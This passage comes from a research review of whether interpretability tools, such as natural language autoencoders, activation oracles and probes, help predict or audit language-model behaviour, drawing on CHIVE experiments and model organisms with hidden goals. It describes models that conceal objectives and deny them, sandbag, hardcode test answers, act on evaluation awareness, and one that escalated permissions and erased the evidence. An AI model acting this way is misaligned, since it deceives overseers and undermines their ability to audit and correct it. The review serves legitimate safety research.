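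The inference was the same in both cases. It would be sound if the NLA's explanations reliably mentioned whatever influenced the model, but they don't, so a factor's absence from an explanation is only weak evidence that it had no influence.

Explanations can also point to the wrong cause. In a task with software tools for the streaming site Twitch, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only once, as the default value in the description of a different tool, and changing that default stopped the behavior. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA explanations at those tokens often referred to generating examples of famous streamers. Without the explanations, Opus traced the name to the tool description and correctly predicted the effect of the change, with a probability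 of 0.56. It lowered that probability to 0.32 after reading the explanations, because it concluded that the name came from Gemma's own knowledge.

Some explanations did help. A user had pasted in code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly described one odd expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations, when it was only a by-product of the recovery. From the transcript, Opus thought the surrounding code had caused the mistake. But the NLA explanations of Gemma's answer repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization and never mentioned recovered code. Opus changed its mind and correctly predicted that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the expression alone.

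A reader of the forum version of the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, asked whether misleading explanations or missing ones did more harm. The published figures don't show which. The forecasts' drift toward "no effect" suggests that missing causes were common, but the misleading explanations in the Twitch example also moved the forecast in that direction.

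### Causes are rarely in the explanations

Each claim relates a feature of the prompt to a behavior. The tools' outputs nearly always describe both, but a reader of the transcript can usually see both already. To find out how often the NLA's explanations include the relationship, Karvonen and colleagues had a judge read every explanation that the predictor had requested for 479 true claims. The judge found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior for only 3 of the claims, or 0.6 percent. When the judge read the explanations of every token in the transcripts, this rose to only 1.2 percent. Vaguer hints were common but, as described earlier, did not improve forecasts made from the transcript alone.

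This could be because the information isn't in the activations. Whether an edit would change an answer depends on what the model would compute from a different prompt, and an activation reflects only what it computed from the actual one. The researchers suggest that finding out how an edit would affect an answer may require access to the model's weights or to the circuits that connect one activation to another. Bazzani and Mossing cite the CHIVE result when discussing their own test, in which better training recipes didn't help NLAs show whether a misleading hint had caused an error. They suggest that activations may contain little information about counterfactuals, and that NLA explanations may already include all of it.

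Sood's audit suggests the opposite, at least for planted pressure, because linear probes detected its influence better than the NLA explanations did. When the pressure was a statement about what most people had chosen, even a single number from the activation gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the whole explanation. But Sood trained the probes on labelled examples of one kind of pressure. CHIVE's behaviors have thousands of different causes, and nobody could train probes for them in advance.

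To find out why the NLAs leave this out, Sood also tested whether a statement about influence would help the reconstructor. Sood added a sentence to each explanation saying that the user's opinion had or had not changed the model's answer, then measured reconstruction quality. Reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and both gave worse results than an unrelated sentence. Sood concludes that training never rewarded the NLAs for reporting the influence.

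That is a plausible account, but Sood ran this test only on the data where a classifier could already use the explanations to detect influence fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the survey questions, where the explanations failed. The reconstructor was also trained on the NLA's style of text and may be unable to use an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

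One of Sood's comparisons looks more favorable to NLAs than CHIVE does. In five of six runs, a classifier trained on the explanations had an AUROC 0.11 to 0.18 higher than one trained on the question text when predicting whether the pressure had worked. The advantage was smaller over a classifier trained on the model's written reasoning, where that was available. However, the classifiers only counted words and word pairs, so they could get much less from the text than Opus could. Sood also scored each source separately and didn't test whether adding the explanations to the text improved prediction.

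*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes as a general rule that a monitor with access to activations can beat a transcript-only monitor only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle. CHIVE's claims seem to meet this condition, since Opus got about a quarter of them wrong from the transcript. For activations to help, they must also contain the answer, and the tool must put it into words.

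Karvonen and colleagues don't know what a perfect predictor would score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. There was at least a little room to improve on the baseline, since models they trained on such claims slightly outscored Opus on the unfiltered set.

### Suggesting causes instead of choosing between them

Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. CHIVE supplies the hypothesis, and the task is to judge whether it is right, so a tool that was good only at suggesting causes would get no credit.

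Karvonen and colleagues tested this defense on four case studies from the paper that introduced NLAs: the replies in the wrong language, the misreported calculator result, the planned rhyme, and a case in which a model kept stating a wrong answer although its reasoning had reached the right one. They described each behavior without its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predated the NLA paper, for five guesses at the cause. A judge compared the guesses with the cause that the NLA had helped find.

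| Behavior | Opus 4.1, cause among first three guesses | Opus 4.5, cause among first three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreported calculator result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A model that knew only what had happened could therefore usually guess the cause within three tries. This weakens the case for NLAs as a source of ideas, though there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. An NLA can still help an investigator decide which of three plausible guesses to pursue, as it did in the language case.

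Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make choosing between hypotheses the harder problem. They accept that tools may be more useful for scanning many transcripts for unusual readings when there is not yet a behavior to explain, a use CHIVE doesn't test.

### How far the result reaches

Most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. In its system cards, which report on the testing of new models, Anthropic uses the same kinds of tools to study more complex behavior, such as code written to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues think more sophisticated behaviors may have clearer representations, which would make them better suited to these tools. They add that finding no benefit on simple behaviors with checkable causes is hardly encouraging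 for the difficult ones.

The forum reader raised the related possibility that many of the behaviors are habits the model picked up from patterns in its training data, with little intermediate processing for a tool to detect. For example, when Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of fourteen, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. After the agent moved the show to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. If lists in the training data tend to start with the best item, as the reader suggests, Qwen may favor the first item without representing its position as a reason.

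The method also favors people who read transcripts. Every true claim involves a feature of the prompt that someone could see and edit, because the researchers obtained the right answers by editing such features. Samuel Marks, one of the co-authors, acknowledged this in a comment on the forum version. He considers the test fair and became less confident in the tools because of it, but he never expected them to be most useful here. He has more hope for them in two situations where behavioral experiments are impractical. In one, a model refrains from serious harm because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers could check this directly by making the scenario more realistic, but a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone is very hard to build. In the other, a model knowingly gives an answer with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

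Marks's argument is reasonable, but it makes the case for the tools depend on situations where nobody can easily check whether they help. Karvonen and colleagues defend their test as a proxy for such situations, so its value depends on how similar it is to them. They see some similarity, because many of CHIVE's effects come from how the model interprets its input, as with the gift to the crew.

No independent group seems to have repeated the tool evaluation yet. Bazzani and Mossing and Sood both worked with planted cues, and neither gave a capable predictor the transcript with and without explanations.

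### Causal claims in system cards

Anthropic's system cards contain sentences such as "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". Bazzani and Mossing describe one such case, in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

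Taken literally, this claim is only about what the model knew, but Karvonen and colleagues argue that such claims often suggest a counterfactual prediction. Another of their examples is a statement that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, which is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this was illegitimate. CHIVE tests that kind of inference directly, and the tools did not help with it.

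The researchers therefore recommend treating causal claims that rest on tool outputs as only "suggestive evidence" and, where possible, testing them by changing the prompt or activations. They observe that most case studies in system cards lack a transcript-only comparison, so readers usually can't tell how much the tool added. They propose separating what anyone could see in the transcript from what only the tool revealed. The text-only commentary described earlier would be an easy way to do this. If its writer also concludes that the cleanup was an attempt to hide something, the NLA's statement may be true but adds little to the transcript.

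### Claims about belief that don't imply a cause

Some cognition claims are only about what the model represented. In the lock example, "The model thinks this request is a test" could be true even if the model would have refused anyway. Editing the request to look more genuine would then not change the refusal, and a predictor who used the explanation to forecast a large effect would be wrong even though the explanation was true.

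The Twitch example may be a case of this. Gemma could well have represented "xqc" as a famous streamer, as the NLA explanations suggested, but copied the name from the tool description. The explanations would then be accurate about what Gemma represented but misleading about why it chose the name. CHIVE's scoring can't distinguish such explanations from false ones, so the null result isn't evidence for or against the accuracy of NLAs' reports of what models represent.

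The CHIVE results weaken one common argument for trusting claims about a model's cognition, which is that the same tools helped auditors uncover secrets that researchers had trained into models. In those audits, the revealing content stood out because it was absent from the prompt. In CHIVE's ordinary conversations, Karvonen and colleagues found that the NLA explanations seemed largely to repeat patterns the predictor could already see in the transcript, so a cognition claim about such a conversation is more likely to be an inference from the text than the audits would suggest.

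Where in the transcript the tool reads the activation also matters. Karvonen and colleagues note that readings in system cards often use activations from after the model has acted, and that representing a past deception is different from intending one. An activation from before the model wrote its cleanup code would be better evidence of intention.

Marks's example of the knowingly flawed answer shows why a claim can be valuable without implying causation. If a tool could reveal that a model knows its answer is wrong, people could stop relying on the answer, whether or not that knowledge influenced what the model wrote. CHIVE didn't test whether explanations could reveal this about Gemma's many mistakes, although its material would allow such a test. Researchers could collect wrong answers whose errors they know but a transcript reader tends to miss, add correct answers to similar questions,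 and see whether the explanations help the reader tell which answers are wrong.

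## What does the test show when the text does not give the answer away?

A careful reader could find the answers to most of CHIVE's questions in the transcript. A model can be fine-tuned to have a secret, such as a hidden goal, that appears in no prompt or reply. An explanation that names the secret can't be restating the text, and researchers can check it because they chose the secret. On such model organisms, verbalizers report things that no reader of the text could know. But methods that don't use activations often find the same secrets, and the secrets may be easier to read than traits a model picks up in ordinary training.

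### Same text, different weights

The cleanest version of the test fine-tunes two copies of a model to have different secrets and gives both the same prompt $x$. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their weights, the same verbalizer $g$ explains the activation at the same token in each copy:

$$E_1 = g(h(x,\theta_1),\varepsilon_1), \qquad E_2 = g(h(x,\theta_2),\varepsilon_2)$$

A verbalizer that only recovered the prompt and commented on it would write much the same thing both times, apart from random variation in wording. If $E_1$ keeps mentioning one secret and $E_2$ the other, the difference must come from the weights, the only thing that changed. This control is stricter than a text-only commentary, whose quality depends on who writes it, because nobody can tell the two models apart by reading only $x$.

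The text has to be identical across models up to the token that the verbalizer explains. Once the models start to reply, a model hiding the word "moon" may mention the night sky, and a verbalizer could infer the word from that. The verbalizer also must not have learned the secrets, because a verbalizer that had learned the invented facts in PersonaQA reported them even for a target model that hadn't.

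### Secret words

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, made this comparison with twelve models that play the secret-word game Taboo. Each is a copy of one of four open models, fine-tuned to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The researchers used the published NLA for each original model, without retraining it, to explain every token of 384 transcripts. The secret word appears in only 3 of the transcripts, but it appears in the explanations of 14 to 27 percent of the tokens, depending on the original model.

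Some of those tokens are in replies, where a hint could give the word away. The table therefore covers only the user's message and the chat formatting, which are the same for all three copies of a model. It shows the percentage of explanations that name a secret word.

| Original model | The copy's own word | Another copy's word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2 | 0.3 |
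| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5 | 0.3 |

In one example, Gemma-3-12B is asked for "the secret word in this text". At the same token, the NLA's explanation refers to moon trivia for one copy, word associations for "ship" for another, and snow and ice vocabulary for the third.

These figures also show how much a single explanation can help a predictor. Suppose the predictor knows that Gemma-3-12B is hiding one of the three words and considers them equally likely. If wrong mentions are split evenly between the words, an explanation that names "moon" raises the probability of "moon" from one third to

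$$\frac{0.222}{0.222 + 0.0034} \approx 0.98$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, where wrong mentions are more common, the probability rises to 0.81. The predictor can then forecast that the model's hints will be about the moon, which it could not do from the prompt alone.

A real auditor wouldn't have a list of three words to look for, and picking out an unknown word is harder than counting mentions of a known one. Depending on the original model, about 75 to 88 percent of the explanations on the shared text don't name the secret. Those that do also mention other things, as when the moon explanation includes "opposite of the sun". Explaining the original model's activations on the same prompts would help, because only the words that fine-tuning added would then stand out.

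Explaining every token is also slow, since each explanation from these NLAs is about 130 tokens long. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple classifier to choose tokens by their place in the chat, such as the formatting just before the reply. Reading the 5 percent of tokens it chose in a Taboo transcript produced at least one relevant explanation 96 percent as often as reading all of them, compared with 59 percent for a random 5 percent. But the classifier learned from labelled Taboo transcripts, and an auditor looking for a new kind of secret would have no labels.

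In the paper that introduced activation oracles, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 Taboo versions of Gemma-2-9B. They gave the oracle the activations of a whole prompt and asked it directly for the secret word. It was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. These percentages aren't comparable with the NLA figures, which count tokens instead of answers.

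Karvonen and colleagues also tested models that had learned the user's gender in training and denied knowing it, and models that secretly obeyed an instruction encoded in the prompt. On the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier interpretability method scored 52 percent. They state that none of the three kinds of secret can be recovered from the prompt alone. But the instructions were in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, so a capable reader might have found them.

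The oracles matched or beat the best method without access to activations on two of the three tasks, and did worse on the third. That rival method simply had the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is...". So a secret that appears in no transcript can still be easy to extract by sampling from the model in an unusual way.

### The same denial from two models

The weights can also determine whether a sentence is a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has it, so a reader can't tell from the denials which model is lying. The researchers used a probe trained mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same text. After they removed the models' written reasoning, the probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.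 It caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

The researchers ran the full test on eight models with different hidden goals. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of them, just over 0.8 for two more, and 0.63 for a model trained to hide its ability in mathematics, with a median of 0.908. A much simpler method did about as well, with a median of 0.913. In this method, the researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie.

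The selection of cases probably made the test easier. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor had recognized from the model's reasoning and the honest denials that it had not flagged. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out lies with no trace in the reasoning, which are the lies an auditor would most need the probe to detect.

Activation oracles had a smaller part in this study, as one of several checks on the mathematics model. The researchers conclude from these checks that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it out of context, in which case its denial would not be a lie. When the context included an example of the hidden behavior, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But the example also puts the answer back in the text, where a reader could see that the denial was false, so this result supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

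Another of the eight models recommends a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2 percent of its denials to users on the free plan, where it behaves normally. The probe's readings correctly predict the model's behavior in each setting. But an auditor who tested the model only on the free plan would conclude that it had no hidden goal, and would be wrong about how it treats business customers.

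The same design could improve Bazzani and Mossing's test for signs that Qwen3-8B had invented a missing value. One could train a second copy of the model on the real value and have both copies write the same report. The second copy would be recalling the value, while the original would be inventing it. If the explanations described the value as made up in both cases, they would reflect the text rather than what the model knew.

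### A model trained to please reward models

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built the best-known model organism for audits, which has a hidden objective that affects many behaviors at once. During training, a reward model scores a language model's replies, and the language model learns to write replies that score well. The researchers trained their model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so. They did not train it to act on the other five.

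Someone who sees the model put chocolate in a soup might explain this in several ways. The explanations differ in what they forecast:

| Explanation | Recipes | The other 46 trained biases | The five untrained biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds chocolate to recipes | Chocolate | Normal reply | Normal reply |
| It has 47 separate habits | Chocolate | Biased reply | Normal reply |
| It does whatever it thinks reward models favor | Chocolate | Biased reply | Biased reply |

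A predictor tested only on recipes would do equally well with any of the three explanations, however many recipes the test included. Even testing all 47 trained biases would not distinguish a set of habits from a general aim. Testing the five untrained biases does, and Marks, Treutlein and colleagues found that the model acted on those too. A predictor told that the model "does whatever it thinks reward models favor" could therefore forecast behavior that a complete list of the trained habits would miss.

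This explanation helps only a predictor who also knows which biases the model attributes to reward models. Without the list of biases, one might expect longer or more flattering replies, but not chocolate. The five biases also don't show whether the model is trying to score well or has simply picked up a tendency to do what its training documents associate with language models. One test would be to tell the model that a new reward model gives lower scores to recipes with chocolate. If the model is trying to score well, it should leave the chocolate out, but if it is following a habit, it might still add it.

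Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this organism to automated auditing agents, some of which could use an NLA. The agents with an NLA identified the root cause more often than agents with other tools, but they did not find significantly more of the model's individual quirks. They could identify the root cause without seeing the data that had produced the behavior, which earlier automated audits had relied on.

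These two results are consistent. An agent can find a quirk by chatting with the model and noticing the chocolate, so reading the activations adds little. The reason for the quirk is harder to find because a conversation about soup contains nothing about reward models. Knowing the reason also helps forecasting more than finding another quirk would, because the reason applies to the five untrained biases as well.

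The audit scored whether an agent named the right cause, not what anyone could predict from its report. One could test this directly by giving the agents' reports and the 52 documented biases to a predictor who has never heard of the organism, then asking for forecasts on the five untrained ones. It would also help to check whether the agents had read about the organism in training. An agent that had might recognize it from a single mention of reward models in an explanation. The agents without an NLA would have the same background knowledge but would not see that hint.

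### Do the tools help an auditor who can question the model?

One model organism can't show whether a tool helps in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These behaviors include flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a tougher one that explicitly penalized confessions.

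The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one other tool before submitting ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten described the hidden behavior. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

The most useful tools had the model generate text instead of reading its activations. The best one had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, from many different openings written by a helper model, and raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Two similar tools, which had the model write users' messages or continue a reply that someone else had started, reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

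Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly with the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. The five tools averaged a 46.9 percent success rate on these models, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points with models that had received the tougher training.

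Activation oracles were among the better tools in this group. Sheshadri and colleagues recorded the model's activations on 50 general questions, asked the oracle about each token five times, and filtered the output before the agent saw it. The agent did better with the oracle than with chat alone on only 8 of the 14 behaviors, but in some cases the difference was large. For example, one document-trained model is skeptical of proposed laws on AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 14 of 16 with the oracle, and 15 of 16 by continuing raw text.

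None of the tools that use model internals helped with the model that is kind to Anthropic's researchers. This may be because the 50 questions were too general to trigger the behavior. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treats people from different companies, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

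A tool can also supply relevant information that the agent doesn't use. One hidden behavior is to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into the code. An SAE showed active features about the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it to narrow as agents improve. This gap is a reason to be careful with negative results, since the agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model and a stronger one might have worked out what the features implied.

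Unlike CHIVE, AuditBench requires the agent to come up with the hypothesis itself. But it also lets the agent test its ideas by running the model, which CHIVE's predictor could not do. Its results therefore show how much a tool adds to questioning the model, which is usually less than better questioning adds.

### Oracles with blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model being audited can make the oracle worse at auditing it. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with five different secret words, trained oracles on the copies' activations, and asked each oracle for the secret words.

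The effect was clearest for models fine-tuned only on Taboo games in which they gave clues. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71 percent of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it 35 percent of the time. Counting close associations as correct raised the figures to 99, 86 and 51 percent. For models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

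The activations came from the models' replies, many of which contained clues, so some of the 94 percent may be good guesses. The clues don't explain the drop to 35 percent, because all the oracles read the same replies. Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the information had reached them but was lost before they answered.

A plausible reason is that an oracle trained on the "leaf" model can learn to ignore traces of "leaf", which appear in every example but never affect the correct answers to its training questions. Something similar happened in the tampered NLA described earlier, where training removed a sentence about Carthage that was the same in every explanation.

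If that is the reason, it matters for real audits. Torrielli et al. and Karvonen et al. both used tools trained on a model without the secret, and applied them to a copy that had it. The developer of a new model may have no such clean copy and may train the tool on the finished model. The tool might then never learn to mention a trait that is always active, because such a trait, unlike one that affects only some conversations, would not vary between training examples. As a precaution, the developer could train a second tool on an earlier version of the model and compare the two tools' outputs.

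### When the hidden state changes with the prompt

Unlike a secret word, which is the same in every conversation, a model's suspicion that it is being tested comes and goes. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that marks this suspicion with a symbol. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the symbol in its replies but leave thoughts about tests out of its reasoning.

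A tool reads the activations just before the model starts to reason. The researchers score forecasts by checking whether the symbol § appears in the reply, which is the held-out behavior. They built all the tools on the original Qwen, for which § has nothing to do with tests.

No tool was reliable. The best activation-oracle setup had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts, and the best probe had 0.661. The Jacobian Lens, which uses an average of the later layers' effects to estimate the words an activation points toward, reached 0.717. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of ten or more variants on the same prompts. The original Qwen, which read the activations without any training as an oracle, reached 0.580 when its best variant was selected the same way.

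Here the weights stay the same and the text varies, so the text can again reveal the answer. The model wrote § on 99.7 percent of the questions from a multiple-choice exam but on only 5 percent of harmful requests, and anyone who noticed this pattern could predict the symbol fairly well. On one of the four sets, the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.716 for the oracle. The tools therefore missed a hidden state that is closely related to visible features of the prompt.

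The symbol may also be an imperfect label for the suspicion of being tested. The trained model writes § on prompts that look like exam questions, much as the original Qwen mentions tests in its reasoning on such prompts. But the original also suspects that some harmful requests are tests, and the trained model seldom writes § on those. The rate on the harmful requests rose from 5 to 94 percent when the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, so the symbol is connected to the idea of evaluation.

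Fraser-Taliente and colleagues face a similar problem with real suspicions. Their NLA explanations mention tests more often on test transcripts than on ordinary conversations, and less often on tests rewritten to be more realistic. This pattern would be expected whether the explanations report what the model suspects or only describe how artificial the prompt looks. Bazzani and Mossing likewise apply an NLA to one model reading different texts in their tests of latent knowledge and misleading hints.

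The fixed-text design could distinguish between the two possibilities. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one to treat exam questions as tests and the other to treat them as ordinary homework, and explain both copies' activations on the same questions. If an NLA's explanations reflect a model's suspicion that it is being tested, they should mention tests only for the first copy.

### Are implanted traits unusually easy to read?

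Most of the successes above involve models fine-tuned for a single purpose, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that simple techniques can sometimes recover the topic of a model's fine-tuning data. The document-trained models in AuditBench, which were the easiest to audit, fit this pattern.

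Bersia and Gaintseva found traces of this kind even on prompts unrelated to the game. A probe could identify a model's secret word almost perfectly from its activations on these prompts. But the probe was trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned models, so it may have learned to recognize each model instead of its word. When the researchers translated the effect of fine-tuning directly into vocabulary, the secret word was much harder to find on unrelated prompts. For models trained to refuse, the result was sometimes close to chance.

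In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had the oracle describe the difference. On average, an auditing agent that read these descriptions identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance, but did not recognize that anything was wrong with the model. A predictor who knows only the subject knows where to look for strange behavior but can't tell what it will be.

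A common remedy is to mix ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data, so that the secret is a smaller part of what the model learns. Ordinary conversations made up half of the data for the models that gave bad advice and 90 percent for the Taboo models on which the oracle scored 21 percent. The oracle's success on the Taboo models is evidence that the traces don't depend entirely on narrow training. But Karvonen and colleagues caution that real training changes a model in many more ways than their experiments do, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that traits may be harder to find when they emerge gradually.

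The tools added nothing on CHIVE, but comparing it with the organisms doesn't settle the matter either, because they differ in two ways. CHIVE's behaviors arose naturally and their causes were visible in the text, whereas the organisms' secrets were implanted and absent from the text. Either difference may explain why the tools did better on the organisms.

The existing tests lack a trait that nobody implanted on purpose and that the text doesn't reveal. The early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages come close to providing one. One could run the same English prompts through an early version and a later one that no longer switches languages, using one NLA for both. If the explanations mention Russian only for the early version, the mentions come from its weights rather than the prompt. If they mention it equally often for both, the NLA is probably picking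 up signs of a Russian speaker in the text, and a predictor could not use the mentions to tell which version will switch.

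## Does a correct forecast show that the model held the stated belief or intention?

Suppose a tool reports that a model thinks the lock request is a test, a predictor uses this report to forecast a refusal, and the model refuses. Suppose also that controls rule out the possibility that the report just restates the prompt. Whether the model held the belief then depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers have long debated for people, animals and chess computers.

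### Belief as whatever predicts best

The best argument that it does comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can calculate from its physics, or we can rely on its design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The third way is to treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those goals if those beliefs are true. Only this third way is practical against a good chess computer. Nobody can trace its circuits move by move, but a player who assumes that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen can usually predict that it will move the queen.

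For Dennett, a system that people can predict reliably and widely in this way has beliefs in the same sense that anything does. On his view, there is no further inner fact to look for. People already attribute beliefs to one another without ever observing them. Similarly, the claim that "the model thinks this is a test" is justified if it keeps producing good forecasts that no simpler description produces.

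The argument needs many forecasts, since a single refusal is compatible with too many beliefs. A claim that holds up on prompts unlike the ones that suggested it is much harder to replace with a list of habits. In the reward-model organism, for example, one general aim also covered the five untrained biases. Ascribing a belief on these grounds is a claim about the model as a whole. Good forecasts don't show that a particular activation encodes the belief or that the tool read it there, because someone who had only seen transcripts could have ascribed the same belief. If two different sets of beliefs and goals predict equally well, Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about which set is the real one.

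### A belief predicts an action only together with a goal

The forecast about the queen assumes that the computer wants to win. A program that tries to lose to children could notice the same threat and leave the queen where it is. The lock request works the same way:

| What the model believes | What it is trying to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The request is a test | Look safe to the testers | Refuse |
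| The request is a test | Help whenever nobody can get hurt | Comply |
| The request is genuine | Avoid helping burglars | Refuse |
| The request is genuine | Help the user | Comply |

A refusal is therefore consistent both with a model that suspects a test and with one that doesn't. We usually know roughly what people want, so we can infer something about their beliefs from their actions. But an auditor is often still trying to find out a language model's goals, and a predictor who is free to assume any goal can reconcile almost any belief with the outcome.

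How much a correct forecast should raise our confidence in a belief depends on how likely the outcome was without it:

$$\frac{P(\text{belief}\mid\text{outcome})}{P(\text{no belief}\mid\text{outcome})} = \frac{P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{belief})}{P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{no belief})} \times \frac{P(\text{belief})}{P(\text{no belief})}$$

A forecast can score well without giving much evidence that the model held the stated belief. In an example with invented numbers, a model refuses 95 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 90 percent of the time when it doesn't. If we start at even odds, a refusal raises the probability that the model suspected a test from 50 to only 51 percent. If the refusal rates are 80 and 10 percent instead, a refusal raises it to 89 percent. Yet when the model refuses, a predictor who was sure of the suspicion has a lower (better) log loss in the first case,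 at 0.07 bits compared with 0.32. Researchers who want evidence of a belief therefore have to look for outcomes that would be unlikely if the belief were absent.

### Pointing at a state and describing it

The case for no starts with an argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) that a sentence can pick out an internal state without correctly describing what the state does. In the paper's example, an explanation claims that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents a decision to break bad news gently. The claim about "sorry" lets an NLA's reconstructor roughly locate the activation. The claim about bad news may add nothing. If someone replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, any change in the reconstruction score would depend only on how far the new words moved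 the rebuilt vector, not on whether they were true.

This argument is about reconstruction, and Šekrst and Geld don't reject prediction as a test. They prefer the standard set by an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, which answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suppressed an internal feature for Texas and added one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong account of the Texas feature would have led to a different forecast, so the experiment could have refuted it. Šekrst and Geld would credit an explanation in proportion to how many such counterfactual predictions it gets right.

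But ordinary forecasts of behavior can have the same weakness as reconstruction when several states lead to the same behavior. One state might encode that the request looks like a test, and another that the request mentions defeating a lock. If both usually come before a refusal, a tool that detects either one and labels it as suspicion will forecast refusals well.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares true accounts of activations with fluent false ones and measures how little reconstruction depends on a single claim. The NLA's own explanation counts as the true account, and another model writes the false ones by changing a claim or two. In one conversation, the false account only changes "trademark" to "copyright". The monitor is the NLA's own reconstructor, which turns each account into an activation and picks the account whose activation is closer to the real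 one.

The true account had a lower reconstruction error than a version with one false claim in 60.2 percent of comparisons over 35 conversations, but the 95 percent confidence interval, from 47 to 73 percent, includes chance. Reconstruction error is the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one. A false claim increased it by an average of 0.06 degrees, and an account of a different conversation increased it by about 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as a false claim in nearly the original words.

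The study has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the NLA's explanation is true. In the post on robustness, only 7.6 percent of the claims made by small NLAs trained for the same Qwen model were plausible given the text. If the released NLA is nearly as unreliable, some of the rivals replaced one false claim with another, and one would expect a result near chance. Second, the study measures only what the reconstructor can tell apart. A person who read the explanation would immediately pick the true account, because it is identical to the explanation.

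The study tested only claims about the conversation, not claims about beliefs. It does suggest that forecasts can do better than reconstruction at checking some details. For example, whether the activation encodes "trademark" or "copyright" barely affects the reconstruction score, but it could well determine which law the model's reply discusses.

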